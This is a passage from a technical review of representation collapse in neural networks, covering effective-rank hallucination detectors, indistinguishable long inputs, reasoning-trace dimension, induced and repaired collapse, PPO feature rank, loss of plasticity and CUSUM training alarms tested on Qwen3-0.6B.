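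Lowering the temperature narrows the answers without changing what the model has learned, so it mimics this effect of fine-tuning. In Wang, Wei and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, the best version of effective rank had an average AUROC of 0.777 at a temperature of 0.5 but only 0.677 at 0.1, where asking the model about its own answer worked better (0.703). Narrow answers evidently weaken the detector. But it worked almost as well on their two Llama models, which had already gone through chat training, as on Mistral-7B, a base model. A proper test, which no published study seems to have done, would compute effective rank for a base model and its fine-tuned successor on the same questions and count how many errors each model repeats.

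*The Alignment Tax* also reports that token entropy detected wrong answers to grade-school maths problems with an AUROC of 0.72, while answer length alone reached 0.85. Wang, Wei and colleagues did not include answer length among their baselines.

### Long inputs that become indistinguishable

A model must also represent inputs differently when they need different answers, because two inputs with the same final hidden state for their last token get the same prediction. Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) that this state can be nearly the same for different long inputs.

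Their theorem compares a text of $n$ tokens with the same text with its last token repeated once. As $n$ grows, the two final hidden states become arbitrarily close, provided that information about position fades with distance. Because the attention scores are bounded, each token's share of attention is at most proportional to $1/n$, so one extra copy hardly changes the weighted average.

For example, an attention head that gives equal weight to 100 digits, half of them 1s, computes an average of 0.5. Adding another 1 raises the average to 51/101, or about 0.505. With 1,000 digits, it rises only to 0.5005. Many models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next value above 0.5 is about 0.504, so 0.5005 is rounded back to 0.5. Barbero and colleagues therefore expect quantization to make models confuse texts at shorter lengths. If the text contains only 1s, the average is 1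 at any length, and a network with neither position information nor a causal mask cannot count them.

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers gave Gemma 7B pairs of prompts that asked how many 1s a string contained, where one string had an extra 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final hidden states was close to the limit of numerical precision. When the digits varied, the states converged later, but the difference still tended to shrink as the strings got longer. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated.

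The behavioural tests used Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, the model began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. Its counts also got worse quickly as the strings grew, even when it worked through the problem in steps, and its most common answer by far was 100.

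The theorem can explain why a model confuses 150 ones with 151, but not why it answers 100. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the model estimates instead of counting and prefers common numbers. They measured hidden states in Gemma and errors in Gemini, so their evidence does not show that the prompts with the closest hidden states produced the errors.

The researchers offer a second explanation for the copying errors, over-squashing, a term from graph network research for the loss of information that must pass through a bottleneck. Under a causal mask, early tokens can reach the final state by more routes than late ones. In a text of three tokens and a network of two layers, the first token has three routes to the last position, the second has two, and the last has one. The researchers add up the attention along these routes to derive an upper limit on how strongly each token can influence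 the final state. The extra routes for early tokens fit Gemini's better results when the zero came first. However, the derivation treats attention weights as independent of the input, and an upper limit does not guarantee that the influence of early tokens is large.

In later work, *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) extends the comparison with graph networks and, citing earlier evidence, treats the last token as especially prone to collapse. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), by contrast, argues that different inputs always get different hidden states. As a stress test, its researchers wrote prompts that asked for the same translation or sum and differed only in a separator, such as an arrow or a colon. The smallest distance between the hidden states at the separators grew with depth in all three models tested. For translation, it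 rose from 0.7 in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 4.2 in the last.

The two positions are compatible because distinct states can still be too close for the difference to affect a model's output, and because the separator prompts did not contain the long runs of identical tokens that Barbero and colleagues studied. Distances between raw vectors grow when the vectors get longer, so the increase with depth does not prove that later layers separate the prompts better.

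### The dimension of a reasoning trace

Several studies from 2026 examine the path a model's hidden states take as it reasons toward an answer. Most of them measure intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. It differs from effective rank. A curve that winds through hundreds of directions can have a high effective rank, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number gives the position along it.

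Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered general questions, and the researchers recorded the hidden state of the newest token at every step. The intrinsic dimension fell with depth and in many cases ended below ten. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension did not reliably score better on reasoning benchmarks, and some scored worse than models with a higher one.

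They therefore combined this dimension with two other quantities:

$$\mathcal{H} = \ln(D_{\text{world}}) \cdot \frac{V}{\exp(0.1\, D_{\text{stim}})}$$

Here $D_{\text{stim}}$ is the intrinsic dimension of the reasoning trace, $D_{\text{world}}$ is the intrinsic dimension of the model's word embedding table, and $V$ measures how much the hidden states vary along the trace. The score's rank correlation with performance was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

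Model size may explain much of that correlation. The formula for $V$ multiplies the variation by the number of coordinates in the hidden state, which is larger in bigger models, and bigger models usually do better on benchmarks. $V$ also tends to grow with the number of tokens in the trace. Ma and colleagues do not compare their score with a ranking by parameter count. Puzzlingly, they also report that the low-dimensional pattern disappeared when they shuffled the tokens within each trace, although neither intrinsic dimension nor $V$ depends on the order of the points. Because they compared whole models, their results do not show whether a particular trace leads to a wrong answer.

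In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared layers within the same model. When five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters solved grade-school maths problems, intrinsic dimension was lowest in the middle layers. The researchers also gave the models word sequences that followed the same rule in different vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". The two versions had more similar representations in roughly the same middle layers. A classifier trained on one vocabulary recognised the rules in the other most accurately there, while the identity of the words became harder to recover.

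To check whether these layers matter, the researchers removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy fell most when they removed heads that combine information from several sources, which are most common in the middle layers. It fell less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed heads that mainly pass information on. The experiment is evidence that the middle layers matter, but not that low dimension does, because the researchers did not select the heads by dimension. They also did not compare correct with incorrect solutions.

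Intrinsic dimension may also be a poor way to track a reasoning trace over time. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that it stays roughly constant from one reasoning step to the next with each of several estimation methods. If so, a sudden drop might be worth investigating, but intrinsic dimension would not reflect ordinary progress through a problem.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues' *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses the term in a different sense, to mean the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model reaches a given accuracy on its training problems. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on the same maths problems with 14 styles of solution. Solutions written as program code and then executed required 1.5 million parameters and led to 46 percent accuracy on new problems, while answers without any reasoning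 required 5.2 billion and led to 7 percent. Across all styles, those that required fewer parameters tended to lead to higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.93). The result concerns how easy a style is to learn and provides no evidence about similarity between hidden states.

Only *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compares correct and incorrect traces directly. In a reasoning model, hidden states changed more from token to token in correct traces, mainly in the higher layers and near the end of the trace. The gap was small in a model without reasoning training. Here, greater similarity between successive states accompanied errors, as the homogenization hypothesis would predict. But the comparison averages over all correct and all incorrect traces, and the two groups may come from problems of different difficulty. Incorrect traces may also end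 differently, for example in a loop or at the token limit, and the gap is largest near the end, where such differences would appear.

### Useful convergence

Convergence can also help a model reason. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied how QwQ-32B solves puzzles about stacking blocks. The puzzles allow four actions, named pick up, put down, stack and unstack. In the "mystery" version, unrelated words replace these names, so "pick up" might become "attack". The model solved 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 35 percent of the puzzles in one mystery version. With other sets of replacement names, its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent.

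The researchers used 15 sets of names. For each set, they averaged the hidden states at every mention of an action within a stretch of text, then subtracted the mean over all the actions. Early in a trace, the vectors for the same action under different names were dissimilar. They became more similar over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, as the model inferred what the words meant. Vectors for different actions moved apart.

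Part of this separation follows from the subtraction, which makes the four vectors for one set of names add up to zero. If they are equally long and one of them has a cosine of 0.6 with its counterpart under other names, the other three must have an average cosine of −0.2 with that counterpart. The informative result is therefore the rising similarity between equivalent actions. It also rules out a general collapse, because if all four actions had merged, the subtraction would have left little to line up across names.

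Kharlapenko and colleagues then tested whether the converged vectors help. They took vectors from late in successful traces and mixed them into the hidden states early in new traces. From about layer 20 onwards, this raised accuracy more than mixing in random vectors did, and vectors averaged over all sets of names worked best. The gain was fairly small on average but reached 10 percent in some cases. In another experiment, they replaced the hidden states for each action with that action's averaged vector, and the model did better than when they assigned these vectors to the wrong actions. This is good evidence that the model uses the shared representation.

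However, convergence alone does not make a model able to solve the puzzles. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved none of the mystery puzzles by itself, but its vectors converged in much the same way as QwQ's when it processed QwQ's traces, only slightly more slowly. A monitor that tracked only this convergence would give nearly the same reading for both models.

### Similarity and the answers that inputs need

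These studies suggest that similar representations are harmful when inputs need different answers and helpful when they need the same one. If two questions have different correct answers but the same final hidden state, a model that always picks the most probable token must get at least one of them wrong. The counting prompts in Gemma 7B approach this case, and the commas help by keeping apart the representations of strings that the model has to distinguish.

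The block puzzles, where different names for one action call for the same treatment, and the word patterns of Zhang and colleagues support the second half. But inputs can share an answer without their hidden states converging. Prompts with different separators called for the same output, yet their hidden states stayed distinct. A model can still map such inputs to the same token because its output layer can ignore the directions in which their hidden states differ.

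The rule does not apply to repeated answers. Ten samples for one factual question should agree, but their similarity is not evidence that they are true, because the model can repeat an error. The rule also does not help interpret the intrinsic dimension of a trace, because nobody has specified which steps of a solution should resemble each other.

Applying the rule requires knowing in advance which inputs belong together. A monitor could use a fixed set of question pairs, some paraphrases and others nearly identical in wording but with different answers, and compare the distances between paired questions' hidden states across the two groups. This resembles the ratio of within-class to between-class variation in classifiers. Hidden-state statistics are attractive partly because they need no labels, but this test would require someone to write and label the pairs, and anyone with labelled questions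 can also check the model's answers directly. The test would be worth running only if the distances changed before the answers did, which none of these studies measured.

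## Experiments that induce or reverse collapse

So far, most evidence linking homogenization to bad behaviour is correlational. Crowded hidden states might cause errors, errors might cause the crowding (as when a model stuck in a loop fills the text with repetition), or a third factor such as scarce data might cause both. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by deliberately collapsing a healthy network's representations, or by repairing a collapsed network and checking whether its performance recovers.

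Researchers cannot change the rank of a model's representations in isolation. They have to change the architecture, the learning rate or the loss, each of which can also affect performance in ways unrelated to rank. Equally deep collapses with different causes may also behave differently.

### Collapsing a language model on purpose

*Force without transmission* (October 2026) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind on language models. The researchers trained small transformers with 12 or 24 layers and 9 to 11 million parameters to predict the next token of web text. After 1,500 steps, they began multiplying the residual connection by a shrinking factor, which reached 0.02 at step 3,000. Each token's old vector then contributed almost nothing to the next layer, and the averaging in the attention blocks dominated, as expected from the collapse theorem.

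The researchers tracked the stable rank of the last layer's token vectors after centring them. A value of 1 means all the variation lies along a single line. Healthy networks had a stable rank of nearly 8. They counted a network as collapsed when its stable rank fell below 1.5.

The collapsed networks had a loss of 7.55 to 7.63 nats, 1.73 to 1.94 nats higher than healthy networks trained on the same data. On average, they gave the correct next token about a sixth of the probability that a healthy network did. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone would have a loss of 7.64, so the collapsed networks made almost no use of context. Their attention was nearly uniform. Its normalised entropy, which is 1 when every token gets equal weight, was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy networks.

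Two of the first ten networks recovered almost immediately, and the researchers left them out. The other eight stayed collapsed through 4,000 more training steps without treatment, as did all ten networks in a replication.

Complete rank collapse and loss of function clearly occurred together here, but low rank may not have caused all the harm, because weakening the residual connection is destructive in itself. When the researchers ran healthy weights with the factor set to 0.02, the loss jumped to between 24 and 59 nats, far worse than random guessing. They also tried to cause a collapse with the residual connection intact, using strong weight decay or very large initial weights, and failed in all 24 runs. Ordinary models may therefore rarely reach this state.

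### Repairing the collapse

The researchers then tried five loss-based treatments on copies of the eight collapsed networks, while keeping the residual connection weak. Four treatments used one of two loss terms that reward a higher stable rank, with each term tried at two strengths. The fifth penalised similarity between pairs of tokens. None restored the rank in any of the networks, and a version with ten times the strength also failed.

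The problem was where the added loss acted, not how strong it was. One of the terms produced a gradient about 9 percent as large as that of the ordinary training loss, or 31 percent at the higher strength, but hardly any of it reached the layers near the output, where the collapse was becoming complete. The added loss raised the stable rank to between 8 and 9 in the first layer, but the rank was back down to between 1.6 and 2.7 by the middle of the network.

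The ordinary training loss could not reverse the collapse either. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, its gradient on the query and key matrices was below one millionth in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues had already proved that this gradient vanishes in untrained networks when all tokens are identical.

Gradually restoring the residual connection brought the rank back in all 18 networks, but only once the factor had risen to between 0.25 and 1, well above the 0.02 to 0.03 at which they had collapsed. An immediate return to 0.1 rescued two of eight networks, a return to 0.3 rescued seven, and a return to 0.6 rescued all eight. Leaving the networks collapsed for another 3,000 steps before returning to 0.3 reduced the number rescued from seven to one.

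Networks could regain a normal rank without recovering their performance, so an operator who watched only the rank could mistake a damaged network for a healthy one. All 42 networks that regained their rank after the researchers restored the residual connection still finished with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of healthy networks. Part of this gap may reflect lost training time. The gap was larger when the researchers instead damaged networks by multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. In all eight of these networks, the rank collapsed within ten steps and later recovered without treatment, but the final loss was 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than in copies trained without the burst.

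An added loss can repair a collapse if its gradient reaches the right weights. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which compress camera images into vectors and predict how the vectors change after an action. A controller uses the predictions for tasks such as pushing a block to a target. A large component common to all images dominated the models' hidden states. The next part of the network subtracts this component, so a loss applied after the subtraction cannot reduce it. Sun and colleagues instead applied a loss directly to the hidden states.

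They continued training from seven damaged checkpoints, with and without this loss. The loss raised the success rate by 11 to 49 percentage points in four of them and by less than 2 points in one, and lowered it slightly in the other two. In the best case, the success rate was 68 percent with the loss and 19 percent without it. Applying the loss more strongly often gave worse results. Their analysis may explain part of this inconsistency, because the loss amplifies weak differences between hidden states but cannot recreate a direction in which all variation has vanished.

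### Feature rank and clipping in PPO

Reinforcement learning puts unusual strain on a network because the agent's data change as its behaviour changes. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studied this in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate future reward. The agents played six Atari games or controlled four simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

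The researchers recorded the activations of the actor's last hidden layer in many different game states and counted how many directions account for 99 percent of the sum of squared singular values, which they call the feature rank. The feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight MuJoCo set-ups (four tasks with two types of network). Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the MuJoCo tasks. When the agents trained for longer on each batch of experience, the feature rank fell sooner.

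In a fully collapsed actor, every unit in the last hidden layer is dead, meaning its output no longer varies with the input. The actor then chooses actions almost at random, with the same probabilities whatever is on the screen. This raises the entropy of its choices, so someone watching for the more familiar fall in entropy would miss the collapse.

PPO has a safeguard that ought to prevent such sudden damage. It compares an action's new probability with its old one:

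$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $a$ is the action and $s$ is the state of the game. If the action turned out well and $r$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, that example stops contributing to training. This rule, called clipping, treats each state separately, so it relies on updates for one state having little effect on others.

That assumption fails when the hidden states are aligned. Suppose the hidden states in two situations are the numbers 1 and 2, and the actor gives a good action a probability of 0.5 in both. With a limit of 1.2, neither probability should exceed 0.6. Training raises a shared weight, and the probability in the second situation reaches 0.6 first, so its examples stop affecting the weight. The examples from the first situation keep raising it until their own probability is 0.6. By then the probability in the second situation is 0.69,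 which is 1.38 times its old value.

Moalla and colleagues found that real agents exceeded the limits most around the collapse. When the feature rank was high, it did not correlate significantly with the size of the violations. Actors near collapse also became much worse at learning to imitate a randomly initialised network, which helps explain why they did not recover. Moalla and colleagues propose a vicious circle in which a poor representation weakens clipping, and the resulting large updates damage the representation further.

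To test this account, the researchers added a penalty called proximal feature optimization, which discourages large changes in the inputs to the actor's hidden units during an update. Feature rank rose, fewer units died, violations shrank, and performance no longer collapsed in Phoenix and NameThisGame, two of the Atari games. This supports the idea that stabilising the representation protects performance, but it does not show that higher rank was the cause, because the penalty also changes several other things.

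With other interventions, rank and performance did not always change together. Letting the actor and critic share their hidden layers eliminated both the highest and the lowest feature ranks, but still reduced collapse in the same two games. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing made both rank and performance collapse completely. When the researchers hid 90 percent of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too. Resetting the optimizer's running averages raised the rank in Atari games but was not enough to prevent performance from collapsing.

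### Rank across many training settings

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) had already questioned whether rank predicts performance in general. It examined agents that learn from a fixed record of past play. Kumar and colleagues had reported in 2020 that the rank of such agents' hidden states often collapses, and that in many Atari games the collapse coincides with worse play, but this did not establish that one caused the other.

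Gulcehre and colleagues first compared agents that used one algorithm, one small batch size and a few learning rates. Among these, agents with higher rank scored better. When they included more kinds of models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some changes, such as an extra loss or a different activation function, could raise the rank without improving play. The rank also dropped to a minimum early in training, while the agents were learning simple behaviours. Only some agents later entered a phase in which they lost capacity and played badly.

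The two studies, which share two authors, differ mostly in emphasis. Gulcehre and colleagues looked for a link across the whole range of ranks and found no reliable one. Moalla and colleagues found a link mainly at the lowest ranks, and suggest that in Atari games the trouble begins at single-digit feature ranks. The two studies' rank measures are not interchangeable, because Gulcehre and colleagues counted the directions needed to reach 99 percent of the sum of the singular values rather than of their squares, which gives weak directions more weight.

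### Loss of plasticity

A network trained on one task after another can become worse at learning new ones, sometimes worse than a network that starts from random weights. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the preprint of a paper that Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, demonstrates it with handwritten digits. Each new task shuffles the images' pixels differently, so the network has to learn to classify the digits again.

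As plasticity declined, more units died and the effective rank of the hidden states fell. Methods that keep units alive significantly reduced the loss of plasticity, which suggests that dead units are one of its causes. The evidence that low rank is a separate cause is weaker, because dead units also lower the rank. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) also reports rank and training accuracy falling together in four types of network, along with a growing number of duplicate units that compute nearly the same thing.

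These measures need a reference network. In one experiment in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the share of dead units fell during training, although one would expect it to rise. The classifier began with 5 classes and ended with 100, and the more varied test images at the end were more likely to activate any given unit. The researchers therefore compared the classifier with a network they had reset, which faced the same changes in the data.

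A high rank does not guarantee plasticity either. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, proved this by constructing networks that have almost the highest possible effective rank and still cannot learn a particular task. In a simple case with 100 inputs, 98 have perpendicular hidden states of equal length and the other two activate no hidden unit, so the effective rank is 98. Suppose the output weights are zero and the new task requires an answer of 0 for the first 98 inputs, and of 1 and −1 for the last two. The network already gets the first 98 right, so they produce no gradient. It gets the last two wrong, but those errors cannot change the output weights because neither input activates a hidden unit. Training therefore leaves the network unchanged. By contrast, a wide enough network with a random hidden layer can remove nearly all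 the error in one step.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is artificial, but it shows a limitation of rank, which depends only on the inputs, while learning also depends on the answers the new task requires. In their experiments, a measure based on the strength and reliability of the new task's gradient ordered checkpoints by future learning more accurately than rank did. This weakens the case for Liu and colleagues' proposal to use effective rank to judge how well a language model will learn later tasks.

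### Low rank without failure

A low stable rank can even accompany successful learning. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) tracked hundreds of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. One convolutional network reached 90.35 percent accuracy while the stable rank of its most collapsed layer fell to 1.05. Gowda and Mittal also computed RankMe, which they call effective rank. Both statistics compare different training images.

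| Epoch | Test accuracy | Lowest stable rank in any layer | Lowest RankMe in any layer | Average RankMe over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 1.19 | 13.5 | 166 |
| 25 | 77.0% | 1.16 | 18.5 | 65 |
| 100 | 86.5% | 1.11 | 18.3 | 45 |
| 300 | 90.4% | 1.05 | 10.4 | 33 |

The average RankMe fell by four fifths while the network went from guessing to good accuracy. The stable rank of 1.05 means that one direction held about 95 percent of the sum of squares. If the other 5 percent were spread evenly over 24 more directions, RankMe would be between 10 and 11, close to the measured value. These weaker directions can be enough to tell ten classes apart, even when the stable rank is this low. The formulas do not centre the data, so the dominant direction may largely be a component that all the images share.

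High rank, however, did not prevent failure. Eighteen convolutional networks kept a stable rank above 1.5 throughout training, and all of them failed. They had 32 layers and an unusual periodic activation function. Their gradients had vanished, so their high rank was left over from the random starting weights.

The world models of Sun and colleagues seem to be another, less convincing case of low rank without failure. They compared ten training runs with ten reference runs that started from the same random seeds but used a slightly different implementation of attention. After one epoch, five of the ten had a significantly lower rank than their reference. Task success averaged 31.9 percent across all ten runs and 32.0 percent across the references. Their definition of a rank drop explicitly does not require a loss of task success.

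Both groups were doing badly, however. Untrained networks already scored 21.5 percent, and runs with the added loss scored 65 percent. By the end of the second epoch a gap had opened, with the reference group at 48.9 percent and the other group at 40.0 percent. The rank drop may therefore have come before the harm, but this is a guess because Sun and colleagues do not give separate success rates for the five flagged runs.

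Monitoring effective rank alone can miss collapse. Ten runs without any safeguard against collapse eventually gave nearly identical hidden states to all images, yet their median effective rank was 69, compared with 53 in healthy runs. Centring had removed the huge common component, so the statistic was measuring the numerical noise that remained.

### A temporary fall in accuracy

In one recent experiment, by contrast, the hidden units, outputs and accuracy deteriorated and recovered together. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained networks from very small initial weights. Accuracy rose quickly, dropped sharply, and recovered only much later. In a network with one hidden layer that classified handwritten digits, the effective share of hidden units contributing to the class scores fell near the low point and rose again afterwards, as did the variety of classes the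 network predicted across all images.

The mechanism is easier to see in linear networks. If the weights start out tiny, some components of the solution grow much faster than others, and a single one can dominate for a while. The network's overall matrix then has a rank of almost one. A rank-one network without bias terms gives every image the same list of class scores, multiplied by a positive or negative number. It can predict only the class with the highest score in that list or the one with the lowest, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 20 percent. As other components grow, the network can predict more classes again.

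The loss hardly changes while accuracy rises and then begins to fall, so monitoring the loss would not reveal the drop, but anyone with labelled images could measure it directly. Accuracy usually rose more steadily with larger initial weights. However, Gusev and colleagues varied the size of those weights, not the participation of hidden units, so the digit experiment does not prove that low participation caused the errors.

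### How severe a collapse must be

Collapse reliably harms performance only when a network can barely distinguish its inputs. Gowda and Mittal define this state as a stable rank of at most 1.05 that does not later recover, and a RankMe of at most 1.5. All 41 convolutional networks that met this definition classified images at chance level. Gowda and Mittal chose the RankMe threshold using the same networks, so it still needs to be tested on others. Among 4,084 small networks trained on an artificial regression task, only 0.9 percent of those in this state reached a low training loss.

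Less extreme ranks were far less informative. In the same set, 41 percent of the networks whose rank stayed low without meeting the full definition reached a low training loss, compared with 35 percent of those whose rank stayed high. But after adjustment for architecture, optimizer and other settings, the low-rank networks had lower odds of doing so.

The definition also partly describes networks that never learned anything. In a grid of 6,804 runs, every network that met it already did so after the first training step. A network whose representations lie along a single direction can still classify correctly, although Gowda and Mittal suggest that failure is then inevitable. For example, if three classes lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, the scores $-x$, 0.5 and $x$ pick the right class every time. A network fails when different classes land on the same point, which can't be determined from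 rank alone.

An intermediate value can mean little, as world models illustrate. The table shows six runs in which Sun and colleagues trained a second model, INTACT, without their added loss. The middle column gives the share of the hidden states' total squared length that differs between images. The rest comes from their common mean.

| Attention implementation | Share that differs between images | Success after two epochs |
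|---|---|---|
| faster | 0.2% | 27.0% |
| faster | 5.3% | 92.3% |
| faster | 7.1% | 79.0% |
| reference | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| reference | 7.7% | 67.2% |
| reference | 11.4% | 65.8% |

The run with almost no variation failed. Among the other five, runs with more variation had lower success, whereas they would have had higher success if homogenization alone determined performance. With the added loss, the share rose to more than 98 percent and success to about 96 percent. Six runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they make it hard to defend treating every low value as damage.

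A collapse severe enough to be a dependable warning sign usually shows up in simpler measures too. The collapsed language models had a loss close to that of a word-frequency table, and the collapsed image classifiers performed at chance. To interpret milder changes in rank, an operator needs healthy runs of the same model and training recipe for comparison, because the same rank can occur in both successful and failed runs.

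## Tests of representation measures as alarms during training

An operator who has healthy runs of the same model and recipe for comparison can turn a rank statistic into an alarm. Many papers propose statistics for this purpose, but few test them the way an operator would have to use them, by fixing a threshold in advance and applying it to a new run.

### How an alarm accumulates evidence

The operator chooses a probe set, a fixed collection of texts that the model never trains on. Every few training steps, the operator runs the model on these texts and computes a statistic, such as effective rank, from the hidden states. Because the texts stay the same, any change in the statistic comes from the model. The operator estimates the statistic's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from healthy runs, then converts each new value $x_t$ to a standardised deviation $z_t = (x_t - \mu)/\sigma$.

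The simplest rule raises an alarm when one reading deviates too far, but it misses small shifts that persist. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1954 that adds the deviations up:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The slack $k$ is the deviation allowed at each reading, and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A second sum with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$ detects falls. Duan and colleagues' loop alarm uses the same kind of running sum.

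Suppose healthy runs have an average effective rank of 180 with a standard deviation of 2, and the operator sets $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3.5$. A new run then produces these readings:

| Effective rank | Deviation $z_t$ | Sum for rises |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 183 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 182 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 184 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 183 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth reading, although no reading is more than two standard deviations above the average.

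This sensitivity can also cause false alarms. If another healthy run has a steady effective rank of 182, its sum grows by 0.5 at every reading and passes the threshold at the eighth. Raising the threshold would delay the false alarm but not prevent it.

### Damaging a small model on purpose

In October 2026, Wang published the most careful test of such alarms on a language model. He trained Qwen3-0.6B further on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions with answers, and deliberately damaged some of the runs. His probe set was 256 other Dolly texts, with about 31,000 tokens in total. He rescaled each token's last-layer hidden state to the same length, so that massive activations could not dominate, and then pooled them all. He measured damage by the held-out loss on the same texts and did not test the model's answers.

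The first experiment compared four ways of training for 1,000 steps, with three random seeds each. The table shows averages at the end of training. "Lower" means clearly below the ordinary runs.

| Training | Held-out loss | Effective rank | RankMe, centred | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.53 | 175 | 813 | 0.39 |
| Eight examples repeated throughout | 4.43 | 329 | 878 | lower |
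| Learning rate 15 times as high | 3.15 | 183 | lower | lower |
| Only one type of question | 2.59 | 179 | 816 | 0.37 |

Repeating eight examples raised the loss by 75 percent and nearly doubled the effective rank, so the most damaged model had the highest rank. The high learning rate also damaged the model, but it lowered centred RankMe, and the small rise in effective rank was within the variation between seeds.

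With duplicated data, the share of variance in the strongest direction fell from 13 to 9 percent, and the total variance rose from 650 to 820. The average cosine between vectors rescaled in this way equals 1 minus the total variance divided by 1,024, so it fell from about 0.37 to 0.20, which means the hidden states spread out instead of crowding together. Wang does not explain why overfitting had this effect.

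Average cosine similarity was the only statistic that moved in the same direction in all three altered recipes, but it fell, whereas homogenization would raise it. It also fell clearly when the model trained on only one type of question, which raised the loss by just 2 percent, an increase Wang considers too small to count as damage. A falling average cosine may therefore mean only that the training data changed.

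### Testing the alarm on runs it had not seen

When runs follow different recipes from the first step, a change detector has no moment of change to find, and telling the runs apart is easier than noticing that a healthy run has gone wrong. In a second experiment, Wang therefore trained one healthy model per seed for 300 steps, then continued training copies of it in four ways for another 600 steps. One copy stayed on the healthy recipe. The others switched to duplicated data, the high learning rate, or a new domain (GSM8K maths problems, at eight times the normal learning rate).

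He calibrated the alarm's baseline and thresholds on the healthy runs of two seeds, then tested it on all four runs of the third. He did this three times, testing on each seed once, and he fixed the procedure before looking at any damaged run.

The combined alarm used two sums for each of five statistics, one for rises and one for falls, and went off as soon as any of the ten sums passed its threshold. The statistics were centred RankMe, effective rank, the number of directions that hold 95 percent of the variance, average cosine similarity, and a measure of unevenness that gives weak directions heavy weight. Wang compared this alarm with a loss alarm, which went off when held-out loss rose three standard deviations above the healthy average. Wang took measurements every 10 steps. In the table, a positive lead means the combined alarm went off before the loss alarm.

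| Run | Combined alarm (step) | Loss alarm (step) | Lead in the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Duplicated data | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Change of domain | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| Healthy | 60, 460, 450 | none | – |

The combined alarm went off within 60 steps in all nine damaged runs, but it preceded the loss alarm only once, by a single measurement. It also went off in all three healthy runs, where the loss alarm did not. An alarm triggered only by a fall in centred RankMe, which is usually assumed to be the warning sign, never went off on duplicated data.

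### Why healthy runs set it off

CUSUM raised the first false alarm because it adds up small, persistent differences. Centred RankMe was about 814.2 in that healthy run and 813 in the two calibration runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within a run. The difference is tiny, but it is 2.4 standard deviations at every reading. With Wang's slack of 0.5, the sum grows by 1.9 each time and passes 12, his lowest threshold, at the seventh reading. The actual alarm went off at step 60.

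Wang then measured each run's change from its own value at the shared checkpoint, which removes such constant offsets. With this correction, the first healthy run no longer set off the alarm, but the other two still did, at steps 140 and 240, and the combined alarm no longer preceded the loss alarm in any test. He devised the correction after seeing the results, so it would need a fresh test anyway.

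The larger problem is that there were only two healthy runs for calibration. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, each of the ten tests may contribute at most 0.5 percent. With two runs, the observed false-alarm rate of a single test can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, which is too coarse to confirm a rate that low. In a simulation with twelve independent signals, Wang set thresholds that produced no false alarms on two calibration runs. On new healthy data, the combined alarm went off 98.5 percent of the time.

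### Diagnosing the damage

The remaining use for these measures is diagnosis, since the direction in which centred RankMe moves can help distinguish duplicated data from a high learning rate or domain shift. Centred RankMe rose within 30 steps under duplicated data, but its first alarm was for a fall under the high learning rate and in two of the three domain-shift runs. Centring matters because, under the high learning rate, RankMe without centring ended higher in two of three runs, while the centred version ended lower in all three.

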